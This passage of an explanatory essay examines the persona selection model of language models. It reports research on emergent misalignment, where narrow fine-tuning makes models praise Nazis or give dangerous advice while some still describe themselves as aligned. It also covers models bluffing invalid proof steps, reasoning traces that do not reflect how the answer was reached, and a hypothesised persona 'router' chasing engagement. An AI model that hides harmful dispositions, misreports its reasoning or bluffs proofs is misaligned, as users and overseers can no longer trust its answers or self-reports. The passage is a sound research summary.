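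Contradictions that come from limited ability should become rarer as models improve, but the evidence for this is mixed. Models with extended reasoning generally contradicted themselves less in Arcuschin's tests. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had a contradiction rate of 1.84%, about four times that of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although the two were about equally accurate. Raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens also made it slightly more contradictory. With the smaller budget, it often declined to answer for lack of information, while with the larger one it sometimes invented reasons for a yes or a no.

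*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tests how well models detect a contradiction in a chain of reasoning, a skill that matters more here than arithmetic. Among the open models it tested, the two larger ones without reasoning training failed almost completely. The larger reasoning models did better but were still far from reliable, and the paper concludes that size alone doesn't solve the problem. This slightly supports the defence, because a model may be able to add 3 and 5 and still be poor at detecting that its next line conflicts with the sum.

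Falling error rates would not prove the defence right, however, because developers can train away a bad habit whatever its origin.

Averaging over many attempts cancels out random errors, which go in both directions, but not errors that run in a fixed direction. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions over groups of attempts, the variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, while the bias stayed the same. Haiku's leaning towards "No" would also remain after averaging, so it is not a random error.

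The same would be true of the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found, although their counting rule partly guaranteed a fixed direction by excluding pairs whose errors went against the general bias. They have other evidence that the biases are real. Among the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the contradictory pairs remained contradictory when they collected many more answers. They could also partly detect the biases in a model's activations before it began to reason.

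A bias in a fixed direction is still compatible with PSM, because a stage direction would also produce one. A tester could change the scene to find out whether the bias comes from a belief about the Assistant or from a habit triggered by the form of the question. If Haiku says no because the Assistant is wary of trick questions, it should do so less when a child is checking homework and more when the question appears among riddles. The bias should disappear when the model writes lines for a different character, such as a shopkeeper adding up a bill. A habit would persist in all three scenes.

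A third check is whether the model makes the error despite being able to avoid it. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes an experiment in which models read worked solutions with correct steps and a wrong final answer. The models could often solve the problems from the steps alone, but they mostly repeated the wrong answer. Haiku's behavior was stranger because its reasoning ended with the right verdict, but its reply gave a different one. If Haiku shares the usual tendency to follow a stated answer, its tendency to say "No" must have been stronger.

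Arcuschin and colleagues also gave six models problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students, and looked for shortcuts, meaning clearly invalid steps that still led to a correct answer. On one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one example with n = 2, found that it failed, and then claimed that "careful examination" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. When the researchers showed the strongest models their own invalid steps in a new conversation, the models classed them as illogical. On problems where the researchers had already confirmed a shortcut, 65% of new attempts contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%.

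Inability and chance are therefore poor explanations for these shortcuts. The shortcuts are evidence against the claim that the model is portraying a scrupulous Assistant imperfectly, and it may instead be portraying a less scrupulous one quite well. They are not evidence against personas in general, because a student who bluffs through a proof is a very familiar character.

Models don't always use the skills they have. Some answered a factual question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another. This check therefore makes faulty rendering less likely but doesn't rule it out. In Haiku's case, limited arithmetic can't be the explanation, and conflicting directions are a plausible but untested one.

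Marks and colleagues extend the defence from mistakes and contradictions to strings of near-gibberish that get a model to comply with harmful requests. They compare these strings to getting the author of a story drunk. They say the defence would not cover text that does some job other than portraying a character, like the coded message in the story.

### Changing character partway through

A model may also seem inconsistent because it has changed persona. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, and it learns either to lie as Alice or to switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. The difference matters for safety because, if the model switches, a developer who examined Alice and Bob separately would find both honest, even though the system as a whole would still deceive its users.

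Persona switching becomes a weaker explanation the faster the switches happen. Suppose a user asks the model to compare the 2024 Olympics with the 2022 World Cup, and it describes the World Cup in detail but denies knowing anything about the Olympics. Bob couldn't have described the World Cup, so the model would have to change from Alice to Bob, and perhaps back again, within a sentence. If personas can change that quickly, identifying the current one doesn't help us predict the rest of the sentence, and it is simpler to say that Alice is lying.

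How long a persona lasts can be measured. In the earlier example of personas A and B, any two answers correlated at 0.64 if the model kept one persona throughout. If the model instead switches with probability s between one answer and the next, the correlation between answers k places apart is

0.64 × (1 − 2s)ᵏ.

With s = 0.1, neighbouring answers correlate at about 0.51 and answers five places apart at about 0.21. With s = 0.5, answers are uncorrelated, as if the model drew a new persona each time. A gradual drift away from the Assistant would also make the correlation weaken as answers get further apart, so to distinguish switching from drift, a tester would need to check whether several traits change at the same moment.

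A model that switches between personas also needs some way to determine when to switch. In an ordinary mixture, the weights depend on the evidence about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues describe another possibility, the router view, in which post-training creates a mechanism that chooses personas to serve a goal. For example, if developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it might learn to keep several personas available, continually estimate whether the user is getting bored, and change persona when boredom seems likely enough. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it.

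The two accounts predict different changes of character. If a user's messages get shorter and shorter, that is weak evidence that the Assistant was secretly a comedian all along, so a mixture should barely change. A router would switch to the comedian if jokes had kept bored users talking during training.

Marks and colleagues expect a router to be simpler than the personas it controls, so it might work badly in situations unlike its training. Its goal should also be fairly easy to guess from what the developers rewarded. They also expect the model to sound like some persona at every moment. Haiku's reply fits this poorly, since a router would have had to change persona almost as soon as the reply began.

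The router view is compatible with even the strong form of the separable-character picture, because every persona could be coherent and distinct. But it makes the picture much less useful in practice. A developer could understand every persona perfectly and still fail to predict the system, because the goal belongs to the mechanism that chooses among the personas.

Sometimes the Assistant disappears and no other character obviously replaces it. Marks and colleagues cite a case in which users asked a chat model to repeat a word such as "company" many times, and it eventually produced text resembling its pretraining data. In another, a user sent Claude Opus 4.5 only a programmer's placeholder, the word "prompt" in curly brackets, and the model replied with many lines of computer code. It had apparently treated the conversation as part of a program and continued it. These failures are easy to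 understand if a text predictor underlies the Assistant.

### Does long reasoning leave personas behind?

Developers now train models extensively by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable, and this has taught many models to write a long chain of thought before answering. The essay *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, which is about artificial superintelligence (ASI), accepts PSM as roughly true for present models but argues that such reasoning needs no persona. In the simplest form of this reasoning, the model generates an answer, writes "wait", generates another, repeats this a few times and picks the best. The model needs ways to avoid repeating itself, to stop, and to compare each answer with the question. None of these is a character trait, so contradictions between the candidate answers would not be evidence about the model's character.

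The essay replies that a persona can affect both which answers the model generates and which one it selects. In its example, a robot running Claude wants to make coffee, and a baby is in the way. A friendly Claude would not think of kicking the baby aside. If it did, it would see that getting the coffee this way meant kicking a baby, and would choose something else.

The selection step matters more as reasoning gets longer and the model considers more candidates. Suppose each candidate a friendly persona generates has an independent 1% chance of being harmful. The chance of at least one harmful candidate is 5% among five and 63% among 100. If the model selects only for how fast the coffee gets made, and kicking the baby is fastest, it will choose that option whenever it comes up. A persona that influenced only the generation of candidates would therefore lose much of its control over the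 outcome. If the persona also rejects 99% of harmful candidates, the chance that one survives among 100 falls to about 1%.

Reinforcement learning changes both steps, and the essay predicts that it will make them more efficient at whatever task earns the reward. If the reward depended only on the coffee, it would do nothing to preserve the veto. The essay's larger concern is that a model trained to superhuman ability would have to extrapolate how a superintelligent Claude would behave, because its training data would contain no example of one.

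Marks and colleagues agree that goal-directed behaviour doesn't require personas. Neural networks trained from random weights by reinforcement learning have become superhuman at chess and Go with no human characters to imitate. But they expect a language model to reuse the personas it already has, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals. They think this argument could weaken as post-training grows. PSM did not seem to them to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training expanded considerably, though this is an impression and not a measurement.

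Long reasoning may also do less generating and selecting than it appears to. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compares the answers models give immediately with those they give after full reasoning, and finds that the reasoning often reproduces a wrong initial answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) finds that the most common mismatch between written reasoning and a model's internal state occurs when the model has already settled on an answer but keeps writing plausible steps. Replacing the text of those steps left accuracy almost unchanged. Open contradiction between the reasoning and the internal answer was less common, so Haiku's case may be unusual. If models often settle on an answer early, whatever shapes their first inclination, including a persona, could matter more than the length of the reasoning suggests.

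Some evidence suggests that multiple personas appear even within a single piece of reasoning. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai et al., 2026) examined reasoning on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and from ordinary chat models. It used another language model to count the distinct voices in each piece of reasoning and rate their personalities. This rater identified five voices in DeepSeek-R1's work on a chemistry problem, including a disagreeable but conscientious checker and an open-minded one that recalled similar reactions. The voices in the reasoning models varied more in agreeableness and neuroticism than those in comparable chat models, but less in conscientiousness. When the researchers trained base models with rewards only for accuracy and correct formatting, self-questioning and shifts in perspective became more frequent in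 the models' reasoning.

These voices may not be characters. Kim and colleagues checked their judge on transcripts of human debates with the speakers' names removed, and it estimated the number of speakers well. But those debates did have several speakers. The judge might count a single person thinking aloud as two, because that person also raises objections and answers them.

The researchers also strengthened a feature associated with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", in a smaller model's activations. The model's accuracy on an arithmetic puzzle rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. The model also checked its work more, but the researchers estimated that this and similar problem-solving habits accounted for only about a fifth of the gain in accuracy.

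If the voices are characters, reinforcement learning has so far added personas to reasoning instead of removing them. That would support PSM's claim that models reuse what they learned from human text, but would make it harder to treat the whole chain of thought as the Assistant thinking. Contradictory reasoning could then be a useful argument between coherent characters, and a tester looking for incoherence in the Assistant would do better to examine the reply.

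## Comparing what a model does with what it says it is

A tester can also look for incoherence by comparing a model's ordinary answers with its description of itself. The most informative results come from models that researchers have deliberately made harmful, because an accurate self-description from such a model should differ from the usual polite one.

### How narrow training produces broad harm

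Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned chat models to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code. The users in the training examples had not asked for security holes, and the assistant never mentioned them. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in many other fields, and links it to features inside the model that resemble a toxic character.

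Under PSM, such training counts as evidence that the Assistant is malicious. PSM also predicts that training on insecure code shouldn't make the Assistant malicious if the user asks for the code, perhaps to teach a class about security, because supplying it is then only helpful. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment after training of this kind. *The persona selection model* compares the two cases to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

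If training has turned the Assistant into an openly malicious character, that character should describe itself as malicious. It could do so without any insight into its own workings, by answering as such a character would.

### Self-descriptions that follow behaviour

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether this happens in three sizes of GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned each model on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then tried to reverse the effects by training the models on correct answers or secure code.

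To measure harmfulness, they asked each model 320 provocative questions, ten times each, and kept the answer to each question that GPT-4.1 judged most harmful. To measure self-assessment, they asked the models to place themselves between opposites such as good and evil or honest and dishonest. The models did this by choosing a word, giving a number, using a rating scale, or answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for one of the opposites. The table gives averages over the three model sizes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

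| | Harmfulness | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The original models scored close to zero on both measures. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can learn something about a model's safety by asking it.

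The correlation of 0.79 partly reflects the large difference between the original models and the fine-tuned ones. The table shows that the models' self-ratings match their behaviour less closely than the correlation suggests. The trivia models with corrective training behaved slightly more harmfully than the insecure-code models without it, yet rated themselves much less harmful. Corrective training seems to have improved the trivia models' self-descriptions more than their behaviour.

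### Six datasets and two patterns

Weckauff and colleagues extended these tests to an open model, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, and six training datasets: insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice, reckless extreme sports advice, bad legal advice and bad security advice. They asked each fine-tuned model 350 questions on stereotypes, dangerous activities and sensitive social topics. GPT-4o mini rated each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful), and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as harmful.

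The study used four kinds of self-report. The first was the self-assessment that Vaugrante and colleagues had used. In the second, the model read descriptions of two AI systems, one aligned and one misaligned, and gave the letter of the one it judged to be more like itself. In the third, output recognition, it saw one of its own answers beside an alternative and chose the one it thought it was more likely to produce. In the fourth, score prediction, it predicted the rating its answer would get, either before answering or after seeing the answer.

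The models trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned description in 96–100% of runs, while those trained on insecure code, security advice and legal advice chose the aligned description every time. Weckauff and colleagues call the first group coherent-persona models and the second group inverted-persona models.

The difference in self-description doesn't correspond to a difference in harm. When the researchers took the worst of ten answers to each question, 87–93% of the coherent-persona models' answers were harmful. The figures for the inverted-persona models were 65% for insecure code, 97% for security and 92% for law. By this measure, the security model was more harmful than any model that identified with the misaligned system.

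The split between behavior and self-description was less complete on the other self-assessment questions. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), the inverted-persona models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code had rated themselves about the same, so the two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Training had changed how the inverted-persona models described themselves, but not enough to change which description they chose when they had to pick one of two.

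The choice was also rather crude. In one example, the aligned system is cautious, challenges stereotypes and declines harmful requests, while the misaligned one considers gender equality unnecessary. A model that mainly gave bad legal advice might fit neither description, and it could not explain this because it had to answer with a single letter.

### Recognising an answer or preferring a kind of answer

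The models split into the same two groups on output recognition. The coherent-persona models identified 88–99% of their high-harm answers as their own, but recognized their low-harm answers at or below chance. The insecure-code model identified 97% of its low-harm answers and only 14% of its high-harm ones, and the security and legal models showed the same pattern.

Weckauff and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from another company, and the datasets divided in the same way. The last column of the table is the average of the two before it.

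| Training data for Llama | Chose misaligned description | Picked own low-harm answers | Picked own high-harm answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 95% | 59% | 90% | 74.5% |
| Sports advice | 81% | 59% | 81% | 70% |
| Medical advice | 76% | 57% | 67% | 62% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 88% | 25% | 56.5% |
| Security advice | 10% | 71% | 30% | 50.5% |
| Legal advice | 14% | 65% | 41% | 53% |

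The average matters because the researchers always paired a harmful answer with a harmless alternative, and a harmless answer with a harmful one. A model that could not recognise its own answers could still pick the harmless text every time. It would then score 100% on its low-harm answers and 0% on its high-harm ones, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing. The insecure-code models averaged about 56% in both Qwen and Llama, so they showed a strong preference for harmless text and very little recognition.

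The higher averages for the coherent-persona Llama models may reflect some real recognition of their own answers, but each model gave only six to eight low-harm answers, too few to be sure. A better test would offer the model two equally harmful answers, one of which it had written.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested self-recognition in a way that doesn't depend on harm. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, they asked models to tell their own summaries of news articles from Claude's. Fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment reduced the models' accuracy to about chance in every case but one. The models included Qwen 2.5 32B trained on financial and medical advice, the same combinations of model and training data that Weckauff and colleagues had classed as coherent. These models may therefore claim harmful answers as their own because the answers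 look like something a harmful system would write, not because the models recognise them.

Such a preference is still evidence about character, because an openly malicious persona should say it would give the harmful answer even if it can't recognise its own prose.

### Four explanations of the inverted pattern

The coherent-persona models fit PSM well. The other three could have separate dispositions, one for giving harmful answers and another for describing themselves. They could be mixtures in which a malicious persona answers the harm questions and the ordinary Assistant answers questions about itself. They could also be playing one character, either a hypocrite who hides bad intentions or someone who gives bad advice without knowing it. The table shows what each explanation predicts for output recognition, including the test with two harmful answers.

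| | Own harmful answer beside a harmless one | Own harmless answer beside a harmful one | Own harmful answer beside another harmful one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dispositions | Rejects its own | Claims its own | No strong preference |
| Mixture, with the Assistant replying | Rejects its own | Claims its own | No strong preference |
| Hypocrite | Rejects its own | Claims its own | Picks whichever looks better |
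| Unknowing bad adviser | Claims its own | Claims its own | Claims its own |

The published results are mainly evidence against the unknowing adviser, a character who doesn't realise its answers are harmful. Someone who sincerely believes that women make poor leaders, for example, should still agree with an answer saying so when they see it again. But the insecure-code model rejected 86% of its high-harm answers in favour of the harmless alternative. An unknowing character might explain the insecure code, but not the answers about stereotypes.

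A different line of research also suggests that sincere error does less damage than knowing falsehood. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, none of which had harmful content. As the mathematical answers became more wrong, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers but still assigned higher probability to the correct ones in multiple-choice tests.

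Villegas-Suarez and colleagues then taught models one false fact at a time, in two ways. One set of training answers simply asserted the fact, while another described a world in which it was true. The second method caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. PSM would predict this if the first method suggests a liar and the second suggests someone who is mistaken.

However, the evidence about belief is not entirely consistent. The researchers also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to measure how well a model still distinguished truth from falsehood. In the first experiment, the most misaligned models did this less well, but in the second they did it better. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also found slightly more misalignment from subtly wrong advice than from obviously wrong advice.

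### A hypocrite or a mixture

The assistant in the insecure-code data hides the flaws in its code from the user, so the data seem to describe a hypocrite. A hypocrite would be one coherent persona that rejects its own harmful answers and claims to be safe, as these models did.

However, if the model is deliberately understating its misalignment, it is doing so carelessly. It gives openly harmful answers to provocative questions, and it rates itself 0.28–0.41 on the misalignment scale when a rating near zero would hide the problem better.

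Score prediction also gives little support to the idea that the models are hypocrites. All six Qwen models, coherent and inverted alike, underestimated the harmfulness of their harmful answers and overestimated that of their harmless ones. Hypocrisy could explain the first error but not the second. The models also made the same errors when they rated other models' answers, where a hypocrite would have nothing to hide. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a tendency to favour middling scores would produce these errors in every model, so although the test shows no sign of hypocrisy, it can't rule it out.

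A mixture could take two forms. In the simpler one, the malicious persona is equally likely to appear whatever the question. The researchers could have missed this because they asked the model about each of 150 pairs of descriptions ten times and recorded the majority answer. If a malicious persona gave 10% of the replies, it would almost never give the majority answer, and the model would appear to choose the aligned description every time. At 30%, it would give at least six of the ten replies for about seven pairs.

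This form might fit the insecure-code model. If that model were equally likely to answer any question harmfully, a worst-of-ten figure of 65% would mean only 10% of its individual answers were harmful. The security model is harder to explain this way, because its figure of 97% implies a rate of at least 30%.

In the other form, the context determines which persona appears. Dubiński and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. When the researchers told it to write its answers in a Python template, 25% were misaligned.

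They also trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. This difference is hard to attribute to a single character. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas" that depend on such cues.

Some other results fit less well with the idea that the model chooses between characters. Some training prompts included requests for bad behaviour, so that the behaviour would not reflect on the Assistant's character. These prompts later triggered misalignment, and so did prompts with a similar form but the opposite meaning. If the model were inferring who was speaking, a prompt with the opposite meaning should have pointed to a different persona. The form of the prompt may therefore activate a harmful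 disposition directly.

To test for a context-dependent mixture, researchers could ask the inverted-persona models to choose between the two descriptions in a format taken from their training data. If a malicious persona takes over, the insecure-code model should choose the misaligned description when answering in a Python template. Tagade and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code. The model usually identified itself correctly when they asked "Who are you?", but its answers became inconsistent when they told it to reply as a Python string. This shows that the format affects how the model describes itself, but it doesn't show that a malicious persona takes over.

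### Separate dispositions and an unsettled character

Weckauff and colleagues favour a version of separate dispositions, partly because of the nearly unrelated directions for harm and self-description in each model's activations. A direction here is the difference between two average activations, scaled to a length of one:

d = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖.

For the harm direction, m₁ is the average over harmful answers and m₀ the average over harmless ones. For the self-assessment direction, m₁ is the average over answers in which the model called itself misaligned, and m₀ the average over answers in which it called itself aligned. The cosine similarity of the two directions was close to 0 in every model, where 1 would mean they were identical and 0 that they were at right angles.

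This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The directions were also nearly at right angles in the coherent-persona models, so the angle can't explain why only some models describe themselves accurately. The directions also come from quite different tasks, one using written answers and the other mostly words, letters and numbers. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so the result might reflect the tasks more than the traits.

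An experiment on the order of training gives more direct evidence that self-description and behavior are separate dispositions. Weckauff and colleagues trained Qwen on 600 examples in which the assistant claimed to be conscious, and then on financial, medical or sports advice. Compared with training on the advice alone, this increased the models' self-assessed misalignment but barely changed how harmful their behavior was. Self-description can therefore change by itself, at least in the coherent-persona models. But it is not fully independent of behavior, since all six harmful datasets raised self-assessed misalignment somewhat.

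Tagade and colleagues propose instead that this kind of training unsettles the Assistant without replacing it with another coherent character. They asked each model "Who are you?" 100 times, checked whether it named itself or its developer correctly, and counted the distinct kinds of answer. The original models gave one or two kinds, while most of the misaligned models gave many more and were often wrong about who had made them.

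The Qwen models trained on financial and medical advice were among those with fragmented identities, although they described themselves as misaligned very consistently in Weckauff's tests. The fragmented identities count against calling these models fully coherent but don't rule it out, because a malicious character might well lie about its name or give a different one each time. The comparison with the original models also doesn't show how much of the change would result from narrow fine-tuning of any kind.

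To test whether weakening a model's identity causes harm, Tagade and colleagues trained Qwen and another open model to say which of two summaries they had written, but assigned the labels at random. Doing this either before or after the harmful training increased misalignment, which suggests that confusion about identity contributes to the problem. However, about half of the labels were false, and Villegas-Suarez's results suggest that training a model on statements it believes are false can cause misalignment without confusing it about its identity.

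*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* adds evidence from a questionnaire about moral values. With no assigned role, most of the models trained on insecure code still rated fairness and caring for others highly. The original models rated both low when told to play toxic characters. The insecure-code models' self-descriptions therefore differed from those of the toxic characters, which fits the inverted pattern. But the insecure-code models also rated the other moral values in the questionnaire highly, so the result could reflect a tendency to rate almost everything highly.

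On balance, either separate dispositions or a context-dependent mixture best explains the inverted pattern. Either would let the Assistant's usual self-description survive training that changes its other answers. Existing tests do not distinguish the two, because the Assistant and an isolated habit of self-description would answer the questions with the same letters.

### What divides the datasets

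Neither explanation predicts which datasets will produce which pattern. The format of the data might explain the difference. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful advice as programming tasks and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The programming versions caused about half as much misalignment on average. A fine-tuned model's answers were also more harmful the closer the question was to the training data in the original model's activations. Questions about what sort of AI a model is might be closer to conversational advice than to code.

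That could explain why insecure code doesn't change the self-description, but the legal and security datasets also consist of advice. Li and colleagues didn't test either of them, and nobody seems to have measured how similar the questions about self-description are to each dataset.

Li and colleagues also argue that their results are evidence against a general evil persona, because models told to be evil did not show the same relationship with distance from the training data. This counts against a complete change of character, but a mixture of personas would produce the relationship they found if the malicious persona became more likely near the training data.

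The origin of the datasets may matter more than their subject. One research team created all three datasets in the coherent group, and the other three came from elsewhere. The groups might therefore differ in answer length, style, or how obviously bad the advice is. Researchers could test this by rewriting the legal advice in the style of the medical advice and training new models on both versions.

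Such a study should also train each model several times. Weckauff and colleagues used only one random seed, so they could not measure how much the results vary between training runs. The replication in Llama makes an accidental split unlikely. If each dataset had landed in one of the two groups at random, with equal odds, all six would have landed in the same groups in Llama as in the first model only once in 64 times.

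The comparison should report individual answers as well as the worst of ten, because taking the worst magnifies any mistakes by the automated judge. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers, a model that was always harmless would appear harmful on about 18% of questions. Automated judges can be quite unreliable on this kind of material. Li and colleagues compared their judge, a newer model than Weckauff's, with human ratings of 200 answers and found a correlation of only about 0.6.

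Errors by the judge would not explain the two groups, though, because the judge played no part in the choice between descriptions. A low rate of harm in individual answers would not explain them either. The aligned system would be the closer match for a model that is harmful only 10% of the time, but the legal model's worst-of-ten figure of 92% is within the range of the coherent-persona models, which made the opposite choice.

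## Merging models trained on different traits

Model merging lets researchers combine traits deliberately, whereas fine-tuning on narrow data can change several traits by accident. For example, they fine-tune one copy of a model to be extraverted and another to be careless, then combine the two sets of weights arithmetically. The merged model should show both traits at once if they are separate dispositions, but it might alternate between two characters if each copy learned a whole character.

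### How merging works

The simplest method, weight interpolation, takes a weighted average of two models A and B:

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B.

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. Setting λ to 0 gives model A, 1 gives model B, and 0.5 gives the midpoint.

Task arithmetic works with the changes that fine-tuning makes. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones gives a task vector, φ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base. The merged model is

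θ′ = θ_base + Σ αᵢφᵢ,

where αᵢ sets the strength of each vector. With a single vector, a coefficient of 1 recovers the fine-tuned model, 2 doubles the change, and −1 subtracts it. A personality vector is a task vector from training on a personality trait.

Task vectors can interfere, since one may raise a weight that another lowers. TIES deals with this by resetting the smallest changes in each vector to zero, picking the dominant sign for each weight, and averaging only the changes with that sign. If three vectors change a weight by 0.6, 0.4 and −0.3, TIES discards the −0.3 and uses 0.5. DaRE ("drop and rescale") instead deletes a random fraction p of the changes and divides the rest by 1 − p. At p = 0.5, half of the changes are deleted and the others double, so the expected total stays the same but the vectors overlap less.

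More elaborate methods are not always better. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) compared six methods on four models, using twelve fine-tuned versions of each. Only plain task arithmetic reliably improved on the original models, usually by less than 1% on average. However, the study tested knowledge and reasoning, not personality.

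### Why the path between two models matters

Averaging two networks that developers trained separately usually ruins both. The networks may do the same job with their internal units in a different order, so averaging combines units that have nothing to do with each other. Researchers measure the damage with the loss L, the error that training tries to reduce. The loss barrier between two models is

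max over λ of [L(θ(λ)) − (1 − λ)L(θ_A) − λL(θ_B)].

If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode-connected, and every model on the straight line between them works about as well as the original two. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), this usually requires that the models share the early part of their training or that one model's units be rearranged to match the other's. Fine-tuned copies of the same chat model meet the first condition. For instance, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found low-loss straight lines between models given different kinds of safety training.

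Models along a low-loss path still produce competent text. But low loss is little evidence of their character, because a kind writer, a cruel writer and a writer who alternates between the two can all be competent.

### Averaging weights is not taking turns

A model gives each possible next token a score called a logit, z, and assigns it a probability proportional to e^z. If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the logits should change roughly in proportion, so the effects of several task vectors add up:

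z(θ_base + Σ αᵢφᵢ) ≈ z_base + Σ αᵢΔzᵢ,

where Δzᵢ is the change that vector i makes by itself. Adding exponents multiplies the quantities, so the merged model's probabilities are

p(y) ∝ p_base(y) × Π (pᵢ(y) / p_base(y))^αᵢ.

For an equal average of two models, this simplifies to p(y) ∝ √(p_A(y) p_B(y)), so merging multiplies the two models' probabilities, whereas a mixture adds them.

The table shows the difference for a model that chooses a blunt, neutral or warm tone. The example treats tone as a single choice, and its figures are invented.

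| | Blunt | Neutral | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Model B | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Average of A's and B's probabilities | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| Average of A's and B's logits | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Both task vectors added at full strength | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Averaging the logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities for each tone, then dividing by the total. The means are √(0.80 × 0.01) ≈ 0.089 for blunt and for warm, and 0.19 for neutral. Neutral comes out highest because A gives warm a probability of only 0.01 and B gives blunt the same, while neither gives neutral such a low probability. The merged model is closer to a blend than to a mixture, because it is neutral more than half the time, although each parent is neutral only 19% of the time.

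However, the result depends on how much the parents have in common. If A's probabilities were (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and B's were the reverse, averaging the logits would give about (0.48, 0.05, 0.48), and the merged model would nearly always be either blunt or warm. The result also depends on the coefficients. In the last row of the table, the evidence for bluntness and warmth cancels out, but both datasets are evidence against neutrality. If training works like Bayes' rule, as PSM suggests, training one model on both datasets would produce the same result.

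The approximation is imperfect. Adding adapters (compact sets of weight changes) to a model has a nonlinear effect because each layer of the network feeds the next, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of adapters.

Kangaslahti and Alvarez-Melis (2024) provide a rough test in *Continuous Language Model Interpolation yields Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation*. They fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model towards opposite extremes of five styles, such as polite and impolite, and interpolated between the extremes. They also tried adding logits, and trained further models on the two kinds of text in varying proportions. A classifier scored each model's writing from 0 to 1. Compared with the models trained on mixed text, the interpolated models' scores differed by 0.051 on average and the logit method's by 0.109, so the two methods must have differed by at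 least 0.058 on average. Some of that difference may arise because the logit method started from the original model instead of one of the extremes.

Interpolated models closely match the models trained on mixed text in average score, but that score can't distinguish a blend of traits from a mixture. A model trained on equal amounts of polite and rude text should learn to write some of each, as Andreas's network did with its types of author. An interpolated model might write mostly text that is neither very polite nor very rude and still get the same average score.

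### Ten personality vectors

The main study of merged personalities is *Personality Vector*, by Sun, Baek and Kim (2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on ten sets of 10,000 dialogues, one set for a high level and one for a low level of each Big Five trait. They then subtracted the original weights from those of each fine-tuned model to get ten personality vectors. To test the models, they interviewed them with a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, telling each model to imagine it was a real person. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5, and its scores correlated at 0.92 with human raters' scores. The table shows the results of adding or subtracting one vector at full strength.

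| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High vector added | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Original model | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Low vector added | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| High vector subtracted | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Low vector subtracted | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

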